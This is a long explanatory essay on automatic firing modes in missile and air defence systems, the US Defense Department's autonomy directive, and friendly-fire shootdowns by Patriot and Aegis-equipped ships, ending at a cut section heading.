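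When several missiles arrive at once, an officer has much less time to decide on each. The US Navy developed Aegis, which links a ship's radar, computers and weapons, because it expected many anti-ship missiles to attack a group of ships almost simultaneously, according to CSIS's *Maritime Security Dialogue* with Rear Admiral Tom Druggan. If eight of the slower missiles cross the horizon together and an officer spends ten seconds on each, the officer can approve interceptors for only six before the 68 seconds run out.

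The officer could instead approve all eight as a group, which might take no longer than approving one. This would work if the missiles arrived in a tight formation from an empty part of the sky. If friendly aircraft were flying home through the same area, group approval would be much riskier, and the officer would have to check each object separately.

### Ballistic missiles can leave minutes

A ballistic missile, which climbs steeply and then falls towards its target, can be in flight for much longer. Bertuccelli gives flight times of six to seven minutes for the Al Hussein, an Iraqi version of the Scud, and three to four for the shorter-range Al Samoud. He allows about 20 seconds to detect the launch and another 20 to select a launcher and load data into the interceptor. With the officer's check, the total is 50 to 100 seconds. Even against the Al Samoud, the crew could therefore have more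 than a minute to spare, before subtracting the interceptor's own flight time.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot missile system for the US Army for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that a ballistic missile engagement is too complex and leaves too little time for people to take part directly. He adds that a Patriot crew often could not get permission from a distant Air Force commander in time.

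These views partly concern different periods of time. Bertuccelli counts the minutes from the missile's launch, which a satellite or a radar aircraft may report. A battery that gets no such report has only the time after its own radar detects the missile. If the radar detects it 90 kilometres away, falling at 1,500 metres per second, the battery has one minute.

Hawley's point about complexity supports automating the calculations more than it supports automating the decision. An officer could not work out by hand when to launch and where to aim, but one who learns of the attack early could decide that the object is a missile and leave those calculations to the computer. Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles that the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s, worked roughly like this. Somebody authorised it to fire, and from then on, in Hawley's words, "the computer fought the air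 battle". The human decision covered the whole battle, which made sense in a nuclear war high above the atmosphere, where there was little else to hit.

### What crews set and what they can stop

Automatic firing is one of several settings on many of these systems, and some may not have it. *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2021) covers the automated features of 28 air defence systems, many more than the few described here.

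The Phalanx gun needs the least human involvement. It searches for, evaluates, tracks and fires at targets, then checks whether it hit them. The U.S. Navy calls it the only deployed gun of its kind that can do all of this by itself. Defense One (2025) reports that it can shoot at fast incoming objects without human permission. However, somebody must first put it in automatic mode. Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a submission to the British parliament, writes that the gun engages missiles without immediate human supervision "once activated in an automatic mode". For most shots, the last human decision is therefore when to switch that mode on. A captain can leave it off in a strait full of ferries, for example.

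Aegis lets its crew set more of its behaviour. Operators control its radar, decision and weapons programs through "doctrine statements", rules they write for the situation. A statement might cover any object that approaches from the north, below 30 metres and faster than 250 metres per second, and does not answer a friendly radio query. The policy paper *Hands on the Trigger* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) lists Aegis, the Phalanx and the Patriot among systems that can, under defined conditions, select and engage targets without a person firing each shot. Naval Sea Systems Command, which buys and maintains the US Navy's ships, describes automation that makes Aegis less dependent on its operators.

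These rules let the crew make careful decisions in advance, when they have hours instead of seconds. But the rules can only use what the sensors measure. If the crew forgets that a friendly helicopter squadron will return from the north at dusk, the rules will not account for it.

The Patriot's crew has a simpler choice of two modes. In semi-automatic mode the system needs their consent to fire, and in automatic mode it fires unless they veto it. The operator can abort an interceptor in flight in either mode. The crew can also leave the system in automatic mode and put the launchers on standby, which prevents firing until somebody returns a launcher to ready.

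Hawley's main criticism is that the automatic mode is close to all-or-nothing. Once it is on, the crew has few chances to influence the software's choices, so an operator who distrusts a classification can do little except stop the engagement. The Army took the logic of this mode from Safeguard. When the Patriot entered service in 1984, crews were told not to use the mode. They began to use it against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War, and Hawley thinks the Army then came to trust it too much.

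Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts short-range rockets and shells, calculates where each one will land and ignores those heading for open ground. In most public descriptions, an operator decides whether to launch an interceptor and may have only seconds to do so. By these accounts a human is in the loop, although the software has already determined most of what the operator is asked to approve. Public sources are less clear about whether Iron Dome also has a fully automatic mode.

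Trophy, another Israeli system, protects tanks by firing a burst of metal at an approaching rocket or missile. At short range, the crew has no time to approve each shot. A rocket-propelled grenade fired from 100 metres away at 300 metres per second arrives in a third of a second, hardly longer than a person takes to react to a light. The crew instead decides whether to have the system on, which depends largely on whether their own infantry are walking beside the tank, where the burst could hit them.

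### Other reasons to allow automatic firing

Lack of time alone does not justify letting a weapon fire without a human decision, because an army could then justify almost any automatic weapon by making battles faster. Missile defences also have several features that a drone hunting for soldiers lacks.

The main reason some missile defences fire without a human decision is that their targets are equipment, so the hard legal judgments about people never come up. Even whose missile it is hardly matters if it is about to hit a ship.

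A missile's speed and height can also help identify it. An object flying four metres above the waves at 900 metres per second is almost certainly a missile. At 300 metres per second it could be a low-flying jet, but a missile at that speed would give the crew over a minute to respond. A ship could therefore fire automatically only at objects too fast and low to be aircraft and require human consent for the rest, where the crew's judgement is more useful and they have more time to use it.

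Software can also project each object's course to see how close it will come to the ship. An object 27 kilometres away whose course is five degrees off a direct line to the ship will pass more than two kilometres to one side. This rules out most passing traffic, although a missile can turn. It does not rule out aircraft returning to their own carrier, because they fly straight towards it.

The defended area is also small. A gun that fires only within two kilometres of a ship covers about 13 square kilometres, and the crew knows roughly what belongs there. The gun fires at incoming threats, whereas a drone might search a district for targets.

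Bertuccelli suggested that failing to launch a Patriot could lead to thousands of deaths, presumably with chemical or nuclear warheads in mind, while a mistaken launch at a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten people. If *H*, the harm of a wrong shot, is ten deaths and *V*, the value of a right one, is 1,000 lives saved, the sliding scale *H* / (*H* + *V*) requires only about a one per cent probability that the shot is right.

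This explains why crews might leave a radar with known faults in automatic mode, a puzzle that Bertuccelli raised. It also shows that a sliding scale needs a minimum, because a battery that fired on such weak evidence would soon shoot down friendly aircraft.

### How much the supervisor adds

Official descriptions rely heavily on human supervision, which is probably the weakest of the supporting features. A Phalanx supervisor has two to seven seconds to intervene during a missile's final approach. A Patriot operator has longer, but has to notice a problem after hours without one.

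Hawley writes that American air defences have operated for about 20 years under a requirement for "positive human control" that nobody has clearly defined. He says that in practice officials consider it met even with little more than "a warm body" at the controls. He concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated. *Meaning-Less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) also uses air defences to question how meaningful a supervisor's control is.

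Closer supervision is not always better. Hawley points out that in a mass attack, operators who distrust the automation may hold it back so much that missiles get through. He supports highly automated defence in that situation. He wants crews that learn from hard practice cases when to trust the system, and have enough experience to know when a second look is necessary.

A supervisor can do more before an attack than during one. If a crew learns that allied aircraft are about to pass, it can narrow the system's firing rules, take the system out of automatic mode or put its launchers on standby. This takes a minute or two and doesn't require fast reactions, but someone has to tell the crew about the aircraft.

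### The American exemption

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but it exempts supervised missile defences.

Paragraph 1.2.d.(2) covers weapons that select and engage "materiel targets", meaning equipment, for "local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". An operator must supervise these weapons, which may protect installations with personnel or platforms with people on board, such as ships and vehicles. Paragraph 1.2.d.(3) covers supervised weapons that engage materiel targets to defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operations.

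Each condition in the first of these paragraphs matches one of the features above. The weapon attacks equipment, it defends a particular place, there are lives to protect, a supervisor is present, and the attack is too fast or too large for individual decisions. The directive does not define "time-critical". A missile that leaves 19 seconds to respond must qualify, but it is unclear whether one that leaves two minutes does.

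The exemption depends on how the military intends to use a weapon. A gun that is exempt when it protects a ship from missiles would need approval before the military could use it to fire automatically at soldiers on a beach. Commanders need that approval before they use or modify a weapon in ways the exemption doesn't cover. Exempt weapons still need testing, legal review and a written record of why no senior review was necessary.

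The first version of the policy was narrower. The table compares the current text with the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012).

| What the weapon defends | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| A base with people in it | Exempt if it gives "static defense" of the base | Also exempt if it stands elsewhere and defends the base through a network |
| A ship, aircraft or vehicle with people on board | Exempt if it is on board | Also exempt if it defends the platform through a network |
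| An uncrewed vehicle or vessel | Senior approval needed | Exempt, even if the attack is neither time-critical nor a saturation attack |

Scharre reads the 2012 version as requiring people to be with the weapon, where they could physically shut it down if it malfunctioned. Since 2023, a supervisor may be elsewhere. If the supervisor's link to the weapon fails during an attack, it may be impossible to stop the weapon until someone reaches it.

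Networking defences is militarily useful because a launcher on one hill may have a better shot at a missile than the launcher inside the base. But a network can also weaken the argument that there is too little time to ask a person. A radar on an aircraft 3,000 metres up has a horizon of about 234 kilometres for the same sea-skimming missile. If it can detect the missile that far out, defenders have 13 minutes against the slower missile and more than four against the faster one. A force with such a radar and a working link could often ask a person before firing. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole chain from sensor to shot as a weapon system in its own right. That would be a sensible way to judge a networked defence, since the time available depends on the whole chain.

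The exemption for uncrewed platforms is harder to justify. A robotic patrol boat, for example, could have a gun that automatically fires on small craft that rush towards it. The Navy loses a boat if the gun holds fire by mistake, but the gun may kill a family of fishermen if it fires by mistake. Counting only lives, *V* is zero in the *H* / (*H* + *V*) test, so the gun would have to be certain that a craft was hostile before firing. The boat may be protecting something more important, and its supervisor must still follow the law of war. But fast automatic fire is allowed on a crewed ship because sailors would die without it, and this boat has no sailors aboard.

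Scharre noticed the same oddity from the text alone. The condition about time-critical or saturation attacks applies to defending people but not uncrewed vehicles, so the rule is looser where the defender has less at stake. Human Rights Watch (2023) considered the new directive as a whole an inadequate response to the ethical and legal concerns about autonomous weapons, though it also found that the revision had not radically changed the policy.

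These paragraphs may change again. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. Just Security still described the update as pending in late July. An update would be a good opportunity to define "time-critical", or at least to explain why uncrewed vehicles are exempt from the condition.

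### Crowded airspace and aircraft with crews

"Materiel" covers more than missiles. Scharre's examples of what exempt weapons may target include aircraft and vehicles, which usually have people in them. The current Phalanx can also engage helicopters and small fast boats. The exemption therefore allows weapons to select occupied machines as targets, even though they may not select the people inside.

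The presence of a crew makes little legal difference when the target is an enemy bomber, because the crew are combatants. But recognising a target as an aircraft does not establish whose it is. American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, and a target could also be an airliner, whose passengers no one may lawfully attack. An automated radio query, called identification friend or foe (IFF), helps to distinguish friendly aircraft from others, but a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder will fail to reply, just as a missile would.

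How often an alarm is correct depends heavily on the share of real missiles among everything the radar detects. Suppose software catches every missile but mistakes one aircraft in 1,000 for a missile. In a sea battle with ten missiles and 90 aircraft, it would raise about 0.1 false alarms on average, so nearly all its alarms would be correct. Near a busy airport, with two missiles among 10,000 aircraft over several days, it would average ten false alarms and two correct ones, so if it fired at the same setting that was reasonable at sea, it would mostly shoot at aircraft.

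A mistaken shot could also do more harm near the airport. If a missile with an ordinary warhead would kill 30 people and a mistaken shot would bring down an airliner with 200 on board, the probability that the target is a real missile has to exceed 87 per cent before firing does more good than harm. A commander cannot use the low threshold implied by Bertuccelli's figures, because they assume a military aircraft and a catastrophic warhead.

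Lack of time is also a weak reason to fire automatically at most aircraft. An aircraft at 10,000 metres crosses the ship's radar horizon about 430 kilometres away and, at 250 metres per second, takes almost half an hour to arrive. At the same speed, an aircraft at 50 metres leaves the crew about three minutes. They may have to act earlier because the aircraft can release its own missiles from a distance, but they will usually have time to call it on the radio or check its flight history.

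The Army had evidence for this distinction before the Patriot entered service. Hawley's early studies supported the view that the automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary air threats because its rules handled ambiguous situations badly. Safeguard's logic was designed for the edge of space, but the Patriot works lower down, among aircraft, where misclassification is much easier. The argument for firing automatically at ballistic missiles therefore does not extend to everything else a Patriot can shoot down.

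### Small drones

Small drones only partly fit the exception. They have no crew, so hitting the wrong one usually destroys property instead of killing someone. But they are slow enough that one operator can normally deal with a single drone. A drone detected by radar three kilometres away and flying at 40 metres per second takes 75 seconds to arrive, about as long as the slower missile takes after crossing the horizon. If 50 drones arrive together, the operator has only 1.5 seconds for each, and the saturation argument applies in full.

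Attack drones are harder to recognise by their movement than missiles are, because birds, hobby drones, delivery drones and the defender's own reconnaissance drones fly at similar heights. A slow object heading for an ammunition dump is suspicious in a war zone where the army has grounded everything else, but a similar object over an American suburb may be a hobby drone.

Where a weapon is used also affects how dangerous its missed shots are. Defense One notes that a ship in open water is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by firing at a boat speeding towards it. It also reports that greater autonomy is spreading to drone defences on land, where the rounds come down among people. A gun that fires 75 rounds a second and misses with most of them is much more dangerous beside a town than at sea, even when it is aimed at the right target.

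Jamming avoids most of that danger, and the directive has a separate exemption for it. Paragraph 1.2.d.(4) exempts from senior approval autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, and does not require an operator to supervise them. The 2012 text gave some forms of electronic attack as an example. A jammer that picks out a drone and cuts its radio link may therefore run with less oversight than a gun. That seems reasonable if the worst result is a crashed hobby drone, but less so if the drone comes down on a motorway or the jamming disrupts other users of the same frequencies.

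In autumn 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued two orders to speed up American defences against drones. The first, dated September 28, dealt with slow safety reviews and radio-frequency approvals, and aimed to cut the time for approving tested software from months to days or weeks, according to *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026). In a corrected version dated November 5, Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction", according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026).

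As reported, both orders concern how quickly units can get equipment and permission to use it, not who decides to fire at a particular drone, so they are not evidence that the Pentagon has removed people from those decisions. They could still affect how the equipment performs, because a safety review is one of the few chances to find out, before anyone switches on an automatic mode, what the software does when a flock of geese or a medical helicopter crosses the base. An official who has to report every refusal as a risk, but does not have to report an approval that later leads to a wrong shot, has a reason to approve early.

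## When air defences shoot down the wrong aircraft

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries fired at 11 targets. Nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles, one was a British Tornado strike aircraft and one was a US Navy F/A-18 fighter. All three people aboard the two aircraft died. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that 18 per cent of the targets were friendly aircraft, a rate that led the general in charge of the Army's air defence centre to ask for an explanation.

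The Patriot did well against missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged eight of the nine interceptions successful and the ninth probably so. The batteries were there to stop ballistic missiles, and they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. They had no orders to shoot at aircraft. Both mistakes began when the software reported one of these two kinds of missile.

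### A Tornado on its way home

In the early hours of March 23, local time, the Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew's display showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query, got no reply and launched, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

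The software recognised anti-radiation missiles by their flight path and other signs, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were very broad because they had to cover the many types of missile in use around the world, and a descending Tornado met them. The British inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The Tornado did not reply because its transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. The missile battery could send an encrypted query but lacked the codes for a simpler one that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributing cause, though having them would have made no difference if the power failure had prevented every kind of reply.

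The crew also knew little about what else was in the air. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought that with more information they would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose transponder wasn't working. The Tornado was following the published procedures for returning aircraft, but the people who wrote them had not allowed for the Patriots' positions.

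The inquiry says the crew had about one minute, while Hawley says they had less than ten seconds but doesn't specify when that period began. A minute would have been just long enough for the slowest check in Bertuccelli's estimate. It might also have been long enough for the software to reclassify the Tornado, which the inquiry found would probably have happened as the aircraft's flight path changed. But waiting would have been hard for a crew who believed that a missile was about to hit them.

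The evidence indicates that a human was in the loop and approved the Patriot launch. The British inquiry describes a crew who decided to engage and then launched the missile. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew fired in "perceived self-defense" and within their rules. Some press reports make it sound as if the Patriot fired by itself. FlightGlobal, for example, wrote that the missing equipment restricted the battery to "autonomous mode", but in the British inquiry "autonomous" means that the battery was working without its normal links to headquarters.

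### An order to get ready

After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any Patriot fired. Units therefore put their launchers on standby but left the software in automatic mode, according to Hawley (2017). On April 2, two F/A-18s were flying back to their aircraft carrier when a Patriot shot one down near Karbala, in central Iraq.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's summary, one of two accounts of what happened. According to the summary, a battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told its command centre, which also marked the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later, a battery nearer the front made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it. Each unit's report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered two launches.

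In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference between radars caused the software to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the engagement ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted only to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. Because of that setting, the first available launcher fired after his order. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor switched on its own seeker to look for the missile and found the F/A-18 instead.

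Hawley's version seems more likely. His team had read the inquiries' documents and interviewed people who knew the system, whereas Central Command published only a summary. He also regards the order as "tantamount to an order to engage", which could explain why a short summary would describe it as a launch order. But he was a long-standing critic of the automatic mode, and the public evidence is inconclusive. If Hawley is right, the officer removed the only barrier to firing without knowing it, so he neither knowingly approved the shot nor missed a chance to veto it.

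The agreement between the batteries was also weaker evidence than it seemed. Suppose the odds of a real missile start out even, and a battery is ten times as likely to report a missile when there is one as when there isn't. One report raises the odds to 10 to 1, and a second, independent report raises them to 100 to 1. If the same interference would mislead both radars, the second report adds nothing and the odds stay at 10 to 1.

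An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. Central Command decided against disciplinary action.

### Crews who learned to trust the system

General Michael Vane, who described the operators' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", asked how the Army had reached a point where such incidents were almost inevitable. Hawley's team spent much of 2004 on the question and traced the causes to decisions made years before the war.

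In their account, developers automated what they could and left the rest to operators, without working out what the rest was or whether a person could do it. Tests had already shown that the software sometimes misclassified objects. Later versions did not fully correct this, and crews did not learn about it through their training or procedures. Many users still believed that a Patriot would not confuse an aircraft with a missile.

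Training made this worse. Crews practised fixed drills until they were fast, but seldom had to identify ambiguous objects. The Army also put inexperienced people in key positions. Hawley describes a culture of "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". The British inquiry found much the same, and added that the crew that shot down the Tornado had trained on generic threats, not on Iraqi ones or on spotting false alarms. The Army was teaching its crews automation bias, which experiments have also found in people with no such training.

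Hawley had warned of these problems in a 1992 working paper. A senior member of the Army's investigating team later told him that it had "predicted everything that happened". Hawley says, however, that specialists in his field can predict the kinds of error a system will produce much better than how many there will be or when they will occur.

A later test, in 2006, is better evidence for Hawley's account. The Army was trying out new Patriot software meant to correct many of the problems from Iraq. Hawley reports that simulated attacks on friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were "still all-too-frequent". By 2017 the Army had accepted that the system could be wrong and was teaching trainees to question its labels, but he wrote that similar mistakes still occurred when tests departed from the script.

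### More human control

The Defense Science Board recommended "more operator involvement and control", with new software, displays and training to support it. It described the Patriot's operating protocol as largely automatic, which would suit a heavy missile attack. But in 30 days Iraq launched nine ballistic missiles at defended areas, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, a ratio the Board put at 4,000 friendly flights to each enemy missile.

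Raytheon, the Patriot's maker, said the report confirmed that the system had performed as designed, according to SpaceNews. That is consistent with the Board's criticism that the system was designed for a different war. Philip Coyle, a former chief weapons tester at the Pentagon, told SpaceNews that operators could probably have more say in the decision without slowing it much.

If Hawley's account is correct, more human control would have helped in the F/A-18 case, because readying a launcher in semi-automatic mode would not have fired it. It is less clear that more control would have saved the Tornado, because the crew that shot it down already controlled the decision to fire. The Board also recommended repairing the IFF system, sharing data between defences, and giving returning aircraft safe corridors, which fit the Tornado case better.

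The Board wrote that the encrypted IFF system had "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises. Even a small failure rate causes trouble when nearly everything in the sky is friendly. If 2 per cent of 41,000 friendly flights failed to answer, there would be 820 silent friendly flights and nine silent missiles, so only about 1 per cent of the silent objects would be missiles. Telling them apart would then depend almost entirely on the other criteria, which for anti-radiation missiles were too broad.

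The Air Force chose a stricter remedy. After the F/A-18 was shot down, it barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this rule effectively removed the Patriot from combat, because such permission often comes too late. No more missiles came, so the rule's effect on missile defence was never tested.

Failing to intercept a real threat can also be deadly, as an earlier Patriot failure showed. In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, a battery failed to intercept a Scud that hit an American barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The Scud killed 28 soldiers, more than nine times as many people as the two mistaken Patriot shots of 2003. Jeffrey Ding explains in *Machine Failing* that a timing error in the software had made the battery's tracking less precise the longer its computer ran.

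### Better software development

Ding uses Dhahran to argue that such accidents stem mainly from how the Pentagon buys software. Specialists knew of the timing error and had written a fix, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. Closer contact with the crews could have corrected that assumption.

Officials usually set a system's requirements first, and a contractor then designs, builds and tests it in that order. Soldiers try it near the end, when changing the basic design is slow and expensive. Ding argues that if the Patriot's developers had worked with users earlier, they could have built identification software that adapted to the threats in a particular war. The British criticism that the missile criteria were too broad supports his argument.

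Hawley makes the same complaint about military purchasing as Ding, so they differ mostly in emphasis. Ding thinks that even experienced crews could not have reduced the risk much, because the identification problems left them too little time and information. That is too strong a claim for the Tornado, since a crew practised in spotting false alarms might have waited and seen the label change. Ding's explanation fits the F/A-18 better, because a plain on-screen warning that readying a launcher would fire it might have helped more than another month of training.

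They also disagree about whether such accidents are avoidable. Hawley calls them "normal accidents", meaning failures that are bound to happen eventually in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly. Ding accepts that the false track near Karbala partly fits this description, but points out that testers had already found that a Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile. Developers can correct a known fault, so the Tornado's loss was not inevitable in the same sense.

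Ding's comparison of cases is less persuasive than his account of the Patriot. He examines three accidents and one success. The success was a flight-planning program that the Air Force used in the 2021 evacuation of Kabul and repaired within 12 hours while the evacuation was under way. Quick feedback from users clearly helped, but the program did not have to identify anything while under attack. Ding also leaves out weapons that were bought through the usual process and never had such an accident.

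### The USS Vincennes

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had the Aegis system, but the crew made the decision to fire. They mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending towards them. Ding recounts that the official investigation found Aegis had supplied the correct altitude data, which showed the airliner climbing.

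About four minutes passed between the aircraft's appearance on the radar and the decision to fire. In that time someone could have found out that it was climbing, but the display did not show how fast its altitude was changing. An operator had to note one altitude, read another a little later and subtract. The arithmetic is easy, but the operator would have had to do it while the crew thought a fighter was approaching, on a ship that had come to investigate reports of Iranian speedboats attacking merchant ships.

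Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the company that built Aegis, told Ding that he had argued in the 1970s for a display showing whether aircraft were climbing or descending. His managers reasonably objected that the screen had limited space, operators already had a lot to read, and the width of the radar beam could make the calculation unreliable. His supervisor also said that the Navy had never asked for such a display.

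Another possible cause is a change of track number. According to a reconstruction by a naval officer, Kristen Dotterway, Aegis may have changed the airliner's number from 4474 to 4131 and given 4474 to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Anyone who then asked about 4474 would have received accurate data about the Navy aircraft instead of the airliner. Alternatively, the crew may have mistaken the shrinking distance to the airliner for its altitude. Congress and the Navy put more weight on stress and on "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack misread the evidence to fit it.

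These explanations can all be partly true. In this case, four minutes, accurate sensors and a human decision were not enough to prevent the mistake. Software would not necessarily have done better, because the crew had no better way to identify the aircraft than the data in front of them, and a program with the wrong track number could have made the same error faster.

### The USS Gettysburg

Shortly before 2 a.m. local time on December 22, 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One destroyed a jet moments after its two crew members ejected. The other passed one or two aircraft lengths behind a second jet, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The ship's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles like those that Yemen's Houthi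 forces had been firing.

The Navy published a heavily redacted version of its investigation a year later. The ship's IFF system had been failing intermittently for weeks, and so had Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. Link 16 was down for about three hours earlier that evening, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The crew believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed, and their system marked the two jets as "unknown".

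The Washington Times (2025) reports that new operators had just come on duty and did not know about the IFF fault. An operator who thinks the IFF works has reason to treat a missing reply as a sign of a missile. If 98 per cent of friendly aircraft reply and no missile does, a missile is 50 times as likely as a friendly aircraft to give no reply. But if the ship's own IFF is broken, it receives no replies from any object, so a missing reply does not help the operator tell a missile from a friendly aircraft.

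Other sources of information were also weak. The Gettysburg had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed and restored it only shortly before firing. A radar aircraft overhead was having radar trouble. The cruiser was in charge of air defence for the group, but it had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group and had taken no part in planning that day's air strikes.

Even so, the investigators found "multiple data points" that should have shown the crew the jets were friendly. They judged the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" on the information available and faulted the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025). The U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also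 blames a "lack of forceful backup", meaning nobody on the cruiser challenged the mistake strongly enough.

The published accounts do not make clear how long the captain had before the first launch. The second launch came within about a minute of the first. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, but the officer on watch for the carrier group took almost five minutes to give the order to hold fire. A supervisor who could stop the shooting would have had to do so within about a minute of the first launch to spare the second crew.

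The investigators blamed the captain most, but the Navy also found that the IFF software problem affected other ships. Since the incident, the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and started 15 training initiatives. Its response therefore supports both Hawley's emphasis on crews and Ding's emphasis on software.

### Three F-15s over Kuwait

On March 1, 2026, the second day of the war in Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15 fighters over Kuwait. Nobody died. Both governments called it friendly fire, but by March 5 neither had explained how it happened, according to New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026).

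At that point most observers suspected a Kuwaiti Patriot battery, while anonymous sources quoted in The Wall Street Journal blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18. If a fighter pilot shot the aircraft down, the case has little to do with automatic air defence. If a Patriot did, investigators would need to establish the battery's operating mode, what the display showed and how long the crew had to decide. The early reports contain none of these details.

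A shared cause is more plausible than three separate transponder failures. If each transponder has a 2 per cent chance of failing, all three would fail by coincidence only once in 125,000 times. The shared cause could be wrong codes, a fault in the equipment that sent the queries, or someone who did not wait for a reply. Those first accounts gave no evidence that AI was involved, despite the magazine's headline.

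### Why 18 per cent is not an error rate

Two of the Patriot's 11 shots hit friendly aircraft, but that share does not measure how likely a Patriot was to fire at a friendly aircraft on its radar. Coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights, so the Patriots shot down one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 flights. The Defense Science Board points out that about 60 batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If they made two million observations, the error rate was one in a million per observation.

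The 18 per cent figure also depends on how many missiles Iraq fired. If the Patriots had engaged 90 missiles instead of nine and made the same two mistakes, only 2 per cent of their shots would have been wrong. If they had engaged just one missile, 67 per cent would have been. The equipment and crews could have been equally good in all three cases.

A low rate per flight may still be unacceptable. At one loss per 20,500 flights, an airport with 1,000 flights a day would lose an aircraft about every three weeks. That rate is uncertain because it is based on two events. If such errors occur independently, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about one loss per 170,000 flights to one per 5,700, and the interval for the share of wrong shots runs from about 2 to 52 per cent.

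Ding's figure of 25 per cent, or three incidents in 12 engagements, includes a case in which a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired at the battery, and nobody was hurt. This was a serious failure of identification, but the Patriot did not shoot down the F-16, so 18 per cent is the better figure for shots at the wrong aircraft.

### What so few cases can show

The shootdowns differ in nearly every respect that would matter for a comparison between human and automatic decisions.

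| Aircraft | What the equipment reported | What the people could have known | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | The correct altitude, perhaps under a changed track number | That the aircraft was climbing | About four minutes |
| Tornado, 2003 | An anti-radiation missile and no IFF reply | That friendly aircraft were returning to a nearby base | About a minute, or less than ten seconds |
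| F/A-18, 2003 | A ballistic missile | That readying a launcher would fire it, if Hawley is right | Unclear, but probably short |
| Super Hornets, 2024 | Unknown objects | That jets were still landing and the IFF was faulty | Unclear for the first shot, up to a minute more for the second |
| F-15s, 2026 | Not known in early March 2026 | Not known in early March 2026 | Not known in early March 2026 |

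The Tornado, airliner and Super Hornet cases each show that a person can approve firing at the wrong aircraft. The F/A-18 case probably shows that a person can trigger an automatic shot by accident. These cases don't show how often people prevent mistakes, because a decision not to fire rarely leads to a public inquiry. The Gettysburg also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it, and outsiders know this only because the ship had already hit another. Hawley mentions several close calls in the 1991 Gulf War, but only from anecdotes.

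Inquiries have their own biases. Investigators know the outcome, so a clue can look more obvious to them than it did to the crew. Ding adds that military operators usually staff these boards and tend to avoid implicating the senior officials who bought the equipment. The official report on the Vincennes mentions the captain more than 70 times but never mentions the company that developed Aegis.

Accidents are too rare to settle which arrangement is safer. Suppose automatic fire causes one loss per 20,500 flights and human approval would halve this. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, an army would need nearly a million flights under each arrangement, more than 20 times as many as in the invasion of Iraq.

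Simulations can provide that many cases much sooner. An army could replay the same radar tracks, including broken transponders and false missiles, to crews in automatic and semi-automatic mode, then count the friendly aircraft they shoot down and the real missiles they let through. The crews would have to be typical. Hawley warns that the Army's tests often use badly prepared crews, which makes the results hard to interpret. However, a specially selected crew would make a system look safer than it will be in service.

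## What current rules require of the human

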